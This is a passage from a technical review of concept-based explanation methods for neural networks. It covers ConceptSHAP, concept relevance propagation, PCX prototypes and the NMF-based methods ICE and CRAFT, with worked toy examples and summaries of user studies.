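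### Dividing the score among the concepts

To divide a completeness score among the concepts, Yeh and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Each concept's share is the average amount it raises the score when the concepts are added one at a time, taken over all possible orders. In the XOR example, whichever concept is added first contributes 0 and the other contributes 1, so each gets 0.5.

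Yeh and colleagues call the resulting values ConceptSHAP. For concept i in a set C of m concepts, the value is

φᵢ = Σ [(m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m!] × [η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S)],

where the sum runs over every subset S of C that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of concepts in S. The second bracket is what i adds to the concepts in S. The first is the share of orders in which exactly those concepts come before i.

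The Shapley value is the only rule with all four of these properties:

- The values add up to the completeness of the whole set.
- Two concepts that always add the same amount get the same value.
- A concept that never adds anything gets zero.
- If the score is a weighted sum of two other scores, each concept's value is the same weighted sum of its values for those two.

Calculating ConceptSHAP values exactly requires the completeness score of every subset of the concepts, and 53 concepts have about 9 × 10¹⁵ subsets. Yeh and colleagues therefore estimate the values with a regression method called kernelSHAP.

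ConceptSHAP also has a class-specific version, which shows how much a concept helps with zebras, for example. It divides a completeness score for class j:

ηⱼ = (accuracy from concepts on class j − chance on class j) / (accuracy of the model − chance).

The map r is still the one trained on all classes. The denominator also refers to all classes, so a concept's overall value equals the average of its class-specific values, weighted by class size.

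### Searching for a complete set

The same idea gives a way to discover concepts without labelled examples of them. Yeh and colleagues train the concept vectors and the map r together to maximise

log P(correct label | s(x)) + λ₁ × (similarity of each concept to its K closest regions) − λ₂ × (similarity between different concepts).

Both similarities are average inner products. The first term rewards completeness. The other two form an interpretability regulariser, which favours concepts people can recognise. The λ₁ term pulls each concept vector towards a group of image regions, so that a person can look at them and name what they share. K is half the average number of pictures in a class. The λ₂ term discourages duplicate concepts. Yeh and colleagues advise making λ₁ and λ₂ as large as possible while keeping completeness high, usually above 0.95.

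### Shapes, animals and film reviews

Yeh and colleagues first tested the method on artificial pictures for which they knew the right concepts. Each picture contained up to 15 kinds of shape and had 15 yes-or-no labels, which depended on only five of the shapes. Some labels were defined using XOR. A network trained on 48,000 of these pictures reached an accuracy of 0.999. The researchers then used each discovery method to find five concepts. Twenty graduate students judged the results, with eight assigned to each method. They looked at the ten image regions closest to each concept and named the shape the regions had in common.

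| Method | Relevant shapes identified, out of 5 | Alignment with relevant shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| PCA (directions of greatest variation) | 3.9 | 0.88 |
| k-means (averages of clusters) | 3.8 | 0.86 |
| ACE (clusters ranked by TCAV score) | 3.0 | 0.74 |

The alignment score measures how accurately the best-matching concept vectors detect the five shapes, without human judges. The other methods found the same shape twice, mixed two shapes in one concept or picked irrelevant shapes. But the comparison favours the new method because its objective uses the labels. PCA and k-means use only the activations, where the ten irrelevant shapes may be just as prominent as the five relevant ones.

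The second test used a network that recognises 50 kinds of animal with an accuracy of 0.9. The method found 70 concepts, and 53 remained after Yeh and colleagues removed near-duplicates. It discovers concepts for all classes at once, so several classes can share a concept. A grass texture was among the top concepts for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, and an oval head with large black eyes was important for rabbits, squirrels and weasels.

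Ten people then saw four image regions for a concept and chose which of three other regions belonged with them. They chose correctly 73% of the time for the new method, 60% for k-means and 27% for PCA. Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time. Each method was tested on only three concepts, so each percentage comes from 30 answers. The new method's lead over k-means is four answers, which is too few to show that its concepts are easier to recognise.

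For text, Yeh and colleagues used a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative, also with an accuracy of 0.9. Four concepts, each resembling certain ten-word passages, reached a completeness of 0.97. To check that the concepts affect the network, they added five typical passages of one concept to the end of every test review. The average prediction, where 1 is fully positive, was 0.516 for the original reviews and 0.498 when they added random sentences instead.

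| Concept | ConceptSHAP | Average prediction after adding passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1: direct criticism ("worst", "awful") | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2: negative wording ("not", "too", "never") | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3: remarks on plot and characters | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4: strong praise ("excellent", "perfect") | 0.141 | 0.678 |

The two columns measure different things. Direct criticism lowers the prediction far more than negative wording does, yet it has a smaller ConceptSHAP value. Yeh and colleagues suggest that negative wording helps identify mildly negative reviews that the first concept misses. ConceptSHAP also doesn't show the direction of an effect. All four values are positive, although two concepts push predictions towards "negative" and two towards "positive". The values add up to 0.901 rather than the 0.97 required by the first Shapley property, possibly because of error in the regression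 estimate.

### What the scores say about a single input

The concept scores s(x) are local. They show which concepts each region of one picture resembles, but not how much each concept contributes. The rescaling in step 3 also removes information about strength. If β is zero, a region with values of 0.9 for stripes and 0.3 for brown gets the same concept scores as one with 0.3 and 0.1.

ConceptSHAP values are global and can't be traced back to single predictions. In the first section's table, the contribution of stripes to the zebra class was an average of contributions to individual photographs. A ConceptSHAP value of 0.28 can't be broken down this way, because it is a share of an accuracy, and accuracy is defined only for a set of inputs. The method therefore describes which concepts are present in each input and measures how important each concept is globally, but it doesn't show how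 much a concept contributes to a single prediction, which would connect the two.

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, had to change ConceptSHAP to obtain a value for one input, so they replaced accuracy with the model's class probabilities for that input. Their benchmark consists of restaurant reviews that people rewrote to change one aspect, such as the food, while keeping the rest the same. Researchers can therefore compare an explanation's estimate of a concept's effect with the actual change in the model's output.

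The four aspects (food, service, ambiance and noise) had a completeness above 0.9 for every model tested, but the adapted ConceptSHAP values were poor estimates of individual effects. When the language model BERT predicted ratings of one to five stars, the values had an error in direction of 1.11, compared with 1.00 for random guesses. They were better than random on the size of the effect alone, with an error of 0.56 compared with 0.67. ConceptSHAP was at a disadvantage in this test because it had no information about whether an edit made the food better or worse. Even so, the results show that a set of concepts can be nearly complete without giving reliable explanations of single predictions.

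### Accuracy is not agreement

The completeness score relies on the true labels, so it doesn't directly measure whether the concepts reproduce the model's behaviour. *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (2023) uses the score and mistakenly describes it as consistency with the original model. In the film review experiment, a completeness of 0.97 corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.89 from concepts, if chance is 0.5. The model is wrong on 10% of reviews, and the predictions from concepts are wrong on 11%. If these errors fall on different reviews, the two disagree on 21% of all reviews. Completeness can exceed 1 if r learns to correct some of the model's mistakes.

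A second problem is that the learned map r can use relationships between concepts and classes that the model doesn't use. Replacing the labels with the model's own outputs, as Kůr and colleagues do, would not solve this. Keeping the head unchanged doesn't prevent it either, because r only has to produce one suitable activation for each class. Suppose the toy classifier from the first section is tested on zebras on grass and horses in bare yards, and classifies them all correctly. Its zebra score has a weight of zero on grass. But r could learn to output (5, 5, 3) whenever grass is present, which gets a zebra score of 9 and is classified as a zebra, and (0, 0, 0) otherwise, which gets a score of −4. Grass alone would then have a completeness of 1, although the network doesn't use it.

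A theorem in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) makes the same point more generally. For one yes-or-no concept c and a model whose prediction f is +1 or −1, the best accuracy that any r can reach in recovering the prediction is

½ + ½ × Σ |average of f when c = ℓ| × P(c = ℓ),

where the sum runs over the two values ℓ of the concept. The formula contains only the concept's values and the model's predictions. Two networks that agree on these get the same result, even if one uses the concept and the other doesn't.

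A concept's score can also carry information that has little to do with its name. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to output two probabilities, that a handwritten digit is a 4 and that it is a 5, using only pictures of other digits. A second network used these probabilities to predict whether the digit was odd or even. Both true concept labels were "no" for every picture, so they gave no information, but the second network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It had learned to use the way the probabilities varied with the digit's shape.

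A large enough set of concept vectors can be sufficient even if the vectors have no meaning. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, study classifiers trained on concept values taken from an existing network. They find that random directions can give competitive accuracy and prove why in a simple case. If all activations lie in a k-dimensional subspace, their values along k random directions are enough to reconstruct them exactly, and the original head can then make its usual prediction. Three random directions would be enough for the toy classifier.

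The thresholding and rescaling in the completeness score discard some of this information, so the proof doesn't carry over exactly. But Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar acknowledge that values along a random direction contain predictive information. A high completeness score is therefore more convincing if the same number of random directions, with a newly trained r, score much lower.

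## Channels as concepts: concept relevance propagation

ConceptSHAP divides up a network's accuracy, which can't be traced back to single predictions. Achtibat and colleagues instead divide up the class score of one picture and treat each channel of the network as a concept. A channel is one entry of the activation vector, taken at every position in the grid, so a VGG-16 layer whose vectors have 512 entries has 512 channels. Using channels as concepts requires no labelled examples or further training, but it assumes that each channel stands for one recognisable thing.

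### Passing the class score back to the pixels

Achtibat and colleagues build on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method from 2015. LRP passes the score of one class backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share of it, called its relevance.

Suppose a unit j receives inputs aᵢ through weights wᵢⱼ. Input i adds zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to the unit, and the total is zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ. If the unit has a relevance of Rⱼ, it passes this amount to input i:

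Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ.

The relevance of an input is the sum of what it gets from all the units it feeds. The fractions zᵢⱼ/zⱼ for one unit add up to one, so the total stays the same from layer to layer:

Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σᵢ Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ = Σⱼ Rⱼ.

This is the conservation rule. It amounts to attribution completeness at every layer, and not only at the input.

In the toy classifier, the first zebra photograph has the activation (5, 5, 3) and the zebra weights are (0.4, 2.2, 0). The channels therefore have relevances of 2, 11 and 0, which together with the bias of −4 add up to the score of 9. Suppose the photograph has three pixels with values 1, 2 and 1. Channel 1 computes 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 5, and channel 2 computes 0 × 1 + 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. Pixel 2 contributes 4 of the 5 units in channel 1, so it gets 4/5 of that channel's relevance of 2, or 1.6. In channel 2, pixel 2 contributes 6 and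 pixel 3 contributes −1, so pixel 2 gets 6/5 of 11, or 13.2.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | All channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Pixel 2 | 1.6 | 13.2 | 0 | 14.8 |
| Pixel 3 | 0 | −2.2 | 0 | −2.2 |
| Sum | 2 | 11 | 0 | 13 |

The last column is the LRP heatmap.

Conservation fixes the total relevance but not how to divide it among the inputs. In an earlier example, the probability of "zebra" rose from 0 to 1 as the stripes value s went from 0 to 4, and then stayed at 1. A network can compute this with two units, one that outputs s and one that outputs s − 4 when this is positive and 0 otherwise. The probability is a quarter of the difference between their outputs. For s = 7, the units have relevances of 1.75 and −0.75. If the second unit's bias of −4 gets no share, both amounts go to stripes, which end up with 1. If the bias counts as an input, the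 second unit passes −1.75 to stripes and +1 to the bias, so the total is still 1 but stripes end up with 0.

Shares can also become very large when a unit's positive and negative inputs nearly cancel, because zⱼ is then close to zero. Researchers have therefore developed modified rules, and often use different ones in different layers. The ε-rule, for example, moves the denominator slightly away from zero but loses a little relevance. LRP is still used for newer networks. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, use it in a tool that reads out the concepts a language model represents at its intermediate layers.

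### One channel at a time

An LRP heatmap adds together the paths through all channels. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) separates them with a mask. When the backward pass reaches the chosen layer, CRP sets the relevance of every channel except one to zero, then continues to the pixels as before:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × δⱼ × Rⱼ,

where δⱼ is 1 for the chosen channel and 0 for the others.

This selects a single column of the table. The heatmap for channel 2 is (0, 13.2, −2.2), and its sum, 11, is the channel's contribution to the zebra score. The heatmaps of all the channels add up to the ordinary heatmap. CRP therefore shows both where a concept is in a picture and how much it contributes to the score, using about one backward pass per channel.

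An analyst can also add up a channel's relevance over one region of the picture, or trace that relevance to channels in a lower layer. In a picture of a bee-eater (a colourful bird), Achtibat and colleagues traced a channel they call "animal on branch" to lower channels for horizontal pieces of wood and colourful feathers.

### Reading a channel's meaning from reference pictures

The analyst still can't tell from the heatmap and the contribution what the channel stands for. To find out, Achtibat and colleagues look at reference pictures from a whole dataset, which provide the global part of the explanation.

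The usual approach, activation maximisation, selects the pictures that activate the channel most. But a channel can activate strongly without contributing to the prediction, as the grass channel of the toy classifier does. Achtibat and colleagues' relevance maximisation (RelMax) instead selects the pictures in which the channel contributes most to a chosen class, and shows only the parts that the channel's heatmap highlights.

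For a group of channels in VGG-16, the pictures with the highest activations suggested that the channels responded to white strokes in general. The RelMax pictures showed that the network mainly used these channels for strokes in written characters. But RelMax pictures depend on the class, so an analyst who checks only one class may see a single clear meaning and miss the channel's other uses.

CRP and RelMax divide the heatmap of the Northern Flicker, the woodpecker from the first section, into recognisable parts:

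| Channel | Name based on its reference pictures | Main location in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| 210 and 130 | Dots | Torso |
| 10 | Red spot | Head |
| 187 | Black eyes | Head |
| 19 | Elongated dots and stripes | Wings |

The dotted texture contributed most to the prediction, although the head stands out in the heatmap. The reference pictures for channel 10 were all red, which suggests that the colour of the head stripe mattered. Channel 10 was also the second most relevant channel at the tail, where the bird has another red streak. The researchers acknowledge that the names are their own interpretations of the pictures.

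### Switching off a watermark

One way to check a channel's contribution is to remove the channel and see how the prediction changes. Achtibat and colleagues did this for a photograph of a safe with a watermark across the middle. The heatmap highlighted the watermark, which suggested that the network was using it as a shortcut. They set the 20 channels that contributed most in that region to zero, one after another. The channels had helped the prediction, but the network could still recognise the safe without them.

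They then looked for other classes that relied on one of these channels, number 361. The channel was also important for whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers, whose training pictures contained similar watermarks, some of them hard to see. Explaining one photograph had led them to a flaw that affected several classes. But the network also used channel 361 to recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. Deleting the channel could harm those predictions, so Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting only the affected classes.

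### A user study with a black border

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether their explanations help people notice a shortcut. They trained two image classifiers, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the picture. Participants saw explanations of predictions for pictures with the border and said whether the border had affected each prediction. The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and randomly assigned 25 to each of five explanation methods.

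| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with RelMax | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

Grad-CAM, which produces coarse heatmaps, came second. LRP and SHAP fell between it and integrated gradients, which came last. Participants' confidence poorly predicted their accuracy. Those who saw integrated gradients were the most confident, at about 77%, just ahead of the CRP group at 76%. Participants rated the CRP explanations as the least clear.

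CRP's lead is large, but the task favoured it. Participants knew which shortcut to look for, so the study doesn't show that CRP would help them discover an unknown one. The study also tested channel heatmaps and reference pictures only together, so it can't show which helped. Even with CRP, people wrongly blamed the border in more than a quarter of the cases where it had no effect.

### From single predictions to typical strategies

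CRP describes each prediction by a vector of contributions, one per channel. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) turn these local vectors into a global explanation by clustering them, a method they call prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX).

For each class, they calculate the contribution vectors ν of the training pictures and fit a Gaussian mixture model to them:

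p(ν) = Σᵢ λᵢ N(ν; μᵢ, Cᵢ).

Each term describes a bell-shaped cluster. The weight λᵢ is the cluster's share of the pictures, μᵢ is its mean, and Cᵢ describes how the contributions vary together. The mean is a prototype, a typical combination of contributions that leads to this class. Dreyer and colleagues illustrate each prototype with the training picture closest to it.

This avoids averaging a class's different forms together, which was the problem with the espresso pictures in the first section. If the contributions for each picture add up to its class score, a prototype's entries also add up to the average score in its cluster, apart from what biases and modified rules absorb.

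To explain a new prediction, PCX subtracts the prototype from the picture's vector. For one photograph of a flamingo, the difference showed an unusually large contribution from water and an unusually small one from red. A local explanation alone would list both contributions without showing that they were unusual. Log p(ν) measures how unusual the whole combination of contributions is.

The most characteristic concept of the prototype for ImageNet's "carton" class was a faint Chinese watermark over the entire picture. Dreyer and colleagues also found a cluster of training pictures, far from the prototype, that showed cats sitting in cartons. The network was using cat features as evidence for "carton". When the researchers allowed more prototypes, the cat pictures got a separate one.

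A prediction can be typical of its class and still be unsound. Many training pictures of Windsor ties were blurry, and the network had learned to associate blur with the class. As a result, when it classified a blurry picture from an unrelated dataset as "Windsor tie", the prediction looked typical.

Dreyer and colleagues tested whether contributions work better than activations for finding prototypes. They fitted one prototype to each of eight related animal classes and assigned new pictures to the prototypes. In three networks, contributions gave the right class 56%, 67% and 71% of the time, compared with 28%, 40% and 36% for maximum activations. Part of this lead may arise because a contribution depends on the weights of the class as well as on the picture, so two classes can have different contribution vectors even for identical activations.

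The lead was smaller in a faithfulness test, which set the prototype's most important channels to zero and measured the drop in the class score. Contributions scored 12.2, 14.2 and 7.4, and maximum activations scored 11.9, 12.5 and 6.3. The user must choose the number of prototypes. More prototypes describe the class in finer detail but vary more between subsets of the training data, and the estimates of Cᵢ become unreliable when there are few pictures.

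### Projecting relevance onto a named concept

With CRP, people have to name each channel afterwards. Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, instead start with a concept the user has named, such as "wheel", and fit a concept vector to labelled pictures, as in TCAV. Their method, global-to-local concept attribution, runs LRP back to the chosen layer, projects the relevance onto the concept vector, and propagates the result back to the pixels. In object detectors, the ordinary heatmap covered whole objects, while the one for "wheel" concentrated on the wheels. Results differed considerably between concept vectors, so a poor heatmap may be due to a poor vector.

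Motzkus and colleagues point out that the projection breaks the conservation rule. They consider this reasonable because the projection is meant to filter out everything unrelated to the concept. But without conservation, the heatmap no longer sums to the concept's contribution.

The second zebra photograph from the first section shows the problem. Its activation is (5.4, 2.2, 0), and its channels have relevances of about 2.2, 4.8 and 0, which add up to 7. The standard projection of the relevance vector onto the stripes direction, (0.6, 0.8, 0), is (3.1, 4.1, 0), which adds up to 7.2. This exceeds the total for all concepts and differs from the contribution of stripes, which is 5 × 2 = 10. Calculating that contribution requires projecting the activation and the weights separately and then multiplying, but relevance has already multiplied them channel by channel. The projected heatmap can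 show where the network finds evidence related to wheels, but not how much wheels add to the score.

### Does one channel mean one thing?

The toy classifier also shows a problem that can arise when channels are used as concepts. For the first photograph, the channels contribute 2, 11 and 0, while stripes, brown and grass contribute 14, −1 and 0. Neither of the first two channels corresponds to stripes, but both sets of contributions add up to 13, so conservation gives no reason to prefer one set.

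A concept can also be spread over several channels. In a version of VGG-16, Achtibat and colleagues found four channels that all responded to buttons and keys. The network used these channels differently, although an analyst might have merged them. For a remote control, the two channels for round buttons contributed positively and one for keyboard keys contributed negatively. For a laptop, these signs were reversed.

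The older and more serious objection is that a single neuron often mixes unrelated concepts, and a channel is the same neuron applied at every position of the picture. Anthropic (2023) describes a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it packs several into each neuron. Turner, Wu and Batson still took this view in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026). This mixing is a major reason many researchers study sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons.

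In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped find the original examples, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, he now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape they share. He also estimates that, counting positive and negative activations separately, about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to concepts that grow from a common origin. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

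Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be for him to ignore it. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. The essay also offers limited support for the CRP experiments, many of which used VGG-16, a network about as old as Inception v1. Cammarata found that the late layers of the original Inception architecture are still messy when he retrains it. Almost all the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret only after he improved the architecture.

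Much like RelMax, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 contributes the word "John" for two kinds of text that have little in common, one about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and the other about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

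This result is more reassuring for local explanations than for global ones. If a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, an analyst can usually treat its contribution to one prediction as the contribution of one concept. An average over many predictions can be read this way only if the neuron contributes the same concept each time. Channel 361, for example, detects watermarks in some pictures and whiskers in others. Such a channel could pass Shone and Dunlap's test every time, but its average contribution would combine the two concepts. PCX reduces this problem by working within one class, but it still records both uses in the same entry of the contribution vector.

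Other results suggest that neurons are useful units even if some of them have several meanings. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computations as sparse autoencoder features do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies one Qwen model in more detail. Most of the model's neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some mixed unrelated concepts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts studied increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

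Even a small share of a large network's neurons can be too many for a person to read through a complete list of their contributions, even if each neuron has a single clear meaning. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep their error from rising by more than 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000.

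## Factoring activations into parts: ICE, CRAFT and their successors

One way to avoid an unreadably long list of neurons is to combine a layer's channels into a few directions, often 25 per class, that recur in that class's activations. The methods in this section find these directions without labelled examples of concepts, and most use non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF).

### Factoring a small matrix

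Suppose the toy classifier from the first section looks at two new zebra photographs, A and B. Each has an upper region with the animal and a lower region with grass, and the classifier averages the activations of the two regions before it applies its weights. The four activations form the rows of a matrix V. NMF approximates V by the product SP of two smaller matrices, neither of which has negative entries. With two directions, p₁ = (1, 1, 0) and p₂ = (0, 0, 1), the result is:

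| Region | Activation | Coefficient of p₁ | Coefficient of p₂ | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, upper | (12, 8, 0) | 10 | 0 | (10, 10, 0) |
| A, lower | (0, 0, 6) | 0 | 6 | (0, 0, 6) |
| B, upper | (8, 12, 0) | 10 | 0 | (10, 10, 0) |
| B, lower | (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 2 | (0, 0, 2) |

The directions are the rows of P, called the dictionary. All pictures share them, so they are the global part of the explanation. The coefficients in S are local because each region of each picture has its own. NMF fits both matrices by minimising the sum of the squared errors. Here four entries are wrong by 2, which gives a sum of 16, and no other pair of directions gives a smaller sum. To describe a new picture, an analyst keeps the dictionary fixed and finds the non-negative coefficients that give the smallest error.

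Because NMF uses no negative numbers, the parts of an activation can't cancel each other. This suits the many networks that replace negative activations with zero. It also means NMF can't find directions with a negative entry, such as "brown" from the first section, (0.8, −0.6, 0). A concept from NMF can still lower a class score if the class has a negative weight along the concept's direction.

### ICE: contributions plus an error

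*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) applies NMF to the activations of single regions, usually in the last layer before the network averages them. The method, ICE, is called "invertible" because the product SP is also a set of activations, which the prediction head can classify.

Let s̄ᵢ be the average coefficient of concept i over a picture's regions, and let ū be the average residual, the part of the activations that the reconstruction misses. The picture's average activation is then

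ā = Σ s̄ᵢpᵢ + ū.

The head multiplies this by the class weights w and adds the bias b, so

class score = Σ s̄ᵢ(w·pᵢ) + w·ū + b.

Each term s̄ᵢ(w·pᵢ) is a concept's contribution, which is its average coefficient s̄ᵢ times its weight w·pᵢ for the class. The weight is the same for every picture. In the example, w is (0.4, 2.2, 0), so p₁ has a weight of 2.6 and p₂ a weight of 0.

| | Photo A | Photo B |
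|---|---|---|
| Contribution of p₁ | 5 × 2.6 = 13 | 5 × 2.6 = 13 |
| Contribution of p₂ | 3 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Bias | −4 | −4 |
| Score of the reconstruction | 9 | 9 |
| Effect of the residual | −1.8 | +1.8 |
| Original score | 7.2 | 10.8 |

The contributions and the bias add up exactly to the score of the reconstruction, but their sum differs from the original score by w·ū. The explanation gives the two photographs the same zebra score, although the network does not. The errors cancel when averaged over both photographs, so a global explanation could look exact even though every local explanation is wrong.

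Adding a third direction would remove the error, but more than one set of three directions would do this. The channels themselves reconstruct all four activations exactly, and so do (3, 2, 0), (2, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 1). For photo A, the first two channels contribute 2.4 and 8.8, whereas the directions (3, 2, 0) and (2, 3, 0) contribute 11.2 and 0. Both pairs add up to 11.2, so, as with the channels in CRP, a correct total doesn't determine which directions to use.

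If nonlinear layers follow the chosen layer, a concept has no constant weight. Zhang and colleagues then use an average slope, as TCAV does, and the sum is no longer exact.

They compared NMF with PCA and k-means on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and 200 kinds of bird. PCA preserved the network's predictions best, NMF came close, and k-means was worst. With 30 or more concepts, replacing the activations with NMF or PCA reconstructions reduced accuracy by 2–5%.

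The order changed when people had to recognise the concepts. In a study with 157 participants, each person saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose the highlighted concept from five belonging to the same class. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Network and pictures | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
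| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF beat PCA in all three comparisons, but its lead over k-means was significant only for Inception-V3. On ImageNet, participants who saw PCA concepts were about as confident as the others, even though they were wrong more often.

The *Holistic Approach* paper by Fel and colleagues supports NMF as a compromise between accurate reconstruction and stable concepts. On ResNet50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. When concepts were extracted from different subsets of the images, their directions changed most with PCA (instability 0.38), less with NMF (0.14) and least with k-means (0.08). NMF's error of 0.57 is still large, so the residual can't be ignored.

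### CRAFT: crops, sub-concepts and heatmaps

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) applies NMF to the activations of image crops. It collects the images that the network assigns to a class, including those assigned by mistake, and cuts them into crops. Each crop goes through the network separately and yields one averaged activation. NMF then finds 25 directions in these activations, and an analyst looks at the crops with the highest coefficients for each direction to judge what it might mean.

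ICE uses the same directions in every region of a picture, so grass can have the same direction at the top and at the bottom, contrary to their argument that ICE would treat the two as different concepts. The methods differ in that ICE factors activations from single regions of a whole picture, while CRAFT factors activations averaged over crops.

**Splitting a concept.** Late layers tend to merge visual properties that earlier layers keep separate, so one concept may mix several of them. To split such a concept, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it and applies NMF to their activations in an earlier layer. The resulting directions are sub-concepts. They come from a separate factorisation, and nonlinear layers lie between them and the class score, so their contributions need not add up to that of the parent concept.

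**Measuring importance.** CRAFT measures a concept's importance with the total Sobol index, from a field called sensitivity analysis. The analyst multiplies each coefficient by an independent random number Mᵢ between 0 and 1, and records how the class score Y varies. The index for concept i is

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y).

The numerator is the average variance that remains when only Mᵢ can change. With a nonlinear head, this includes the concept's interactions with other concepts. With a linear head, Y is the bias plus the sum of Mᵢcᵢ, where cᵢ is the contribution of concept i. Every multiplier has the same variance, so the index reduces to

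Sᵢ = cᵢ² / Σcⱼ².

If stripes contribute 14 and brown contributes −1, their indices are 0.995 and 0.005. Squaring removes the sign, so the index doesn't indicate whether a concept supports the class or counts against it. Fel and colleagues tested the ranking on more than 100,000 pictures by adding or removing concepts in order of importance. The class score changed faster when they ranked concepts by Sobol index rather than by TCAV score.

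**Finding the concept in the picture.** A heatmap requires the slope of a concept's coefficient with respect to each pixel. But the coefficient comes from a search for the smallest error, and not from a formula that one could differentiate directly. CRAFT uses implicit differentiation, which starts from a condition that holds at the end of the search. For one direction p with a positive coefficient u, the remaining error must be perpendicular to p:

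F(u, a) = u(p·p) − a·p = 0.

When a changes slightly, u must change so that F stays at zero. Its slope is therefore

∂u/∂a = −(∂F/∂u)⁻¹ ∂F/∂a = p/(p·p).

For p = (1, 1, 0), this is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so raising the first channel by 1 raises the coefficient by 0.5. CRAFT solves the same kind of equation for all the directions together, then propagates the result back through the network to the pixels. The resulting heatmap locates the concept by showing which pixels raise its coefficient. CRAFT measures the concept's effect on the class separately, using the Sobol index.

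### An astronaut classified as a shovel

CRAFT's best-known example is a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet50 classified as "shovel". CRAFT found two main concepts. It located "dirt", which is common in pictures of shovels, on the lunar ground, and "ski pants", which people often wear when they shovel snow, on the astronaut's legs.

This plausibly explains the mistake and links one prediction to a pattern across a whole class. But the dictionary describes pictures that the network classifies as shovels, so it is unlikely to have a separate direction for spacesuits. The coefficients can only describe the astronaut's legs using the available directions, and "ski pants" may be only the nearest match. The size of the residual would show how good the match is. Setting both coefficients to zero would show whether the reconstructed activation still produces "shovel".

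### What people learned from CRAFT

Fel and colleagues tested whether CRAFT helps people predict a network's decisions on new pictures. In each of three training sessions, participants saw five pictures with the network's predictions and explanations. After each session, they predicted the network's answers for seven new pictures without explanations. The utility score is their average accuracy divided by that of people who had trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

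| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT, global and local | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT, global only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best heatmap method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

In the husky task, where the network had learned a bias, accuracy in the last session was 95.5% with CRAFT and 62.9% without explanations. Global concepts helped on their own in this task, unlike in the zebra study by Schrouff and colleagues. One likely reason is that participants had to discover a general rule, which is the kind of information a global explanation gives. Local heatmaps added 0.15 to the utility score for huskies but only 0.03 for leaves.

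In the fox task, which involved difficult failures of the network, people did worse with concept explanations than with none. The groups were small, with 22 to 32 people for each concept method. For the husky task, the reported group sizes add up to 76, but the paper gives a total of 84.

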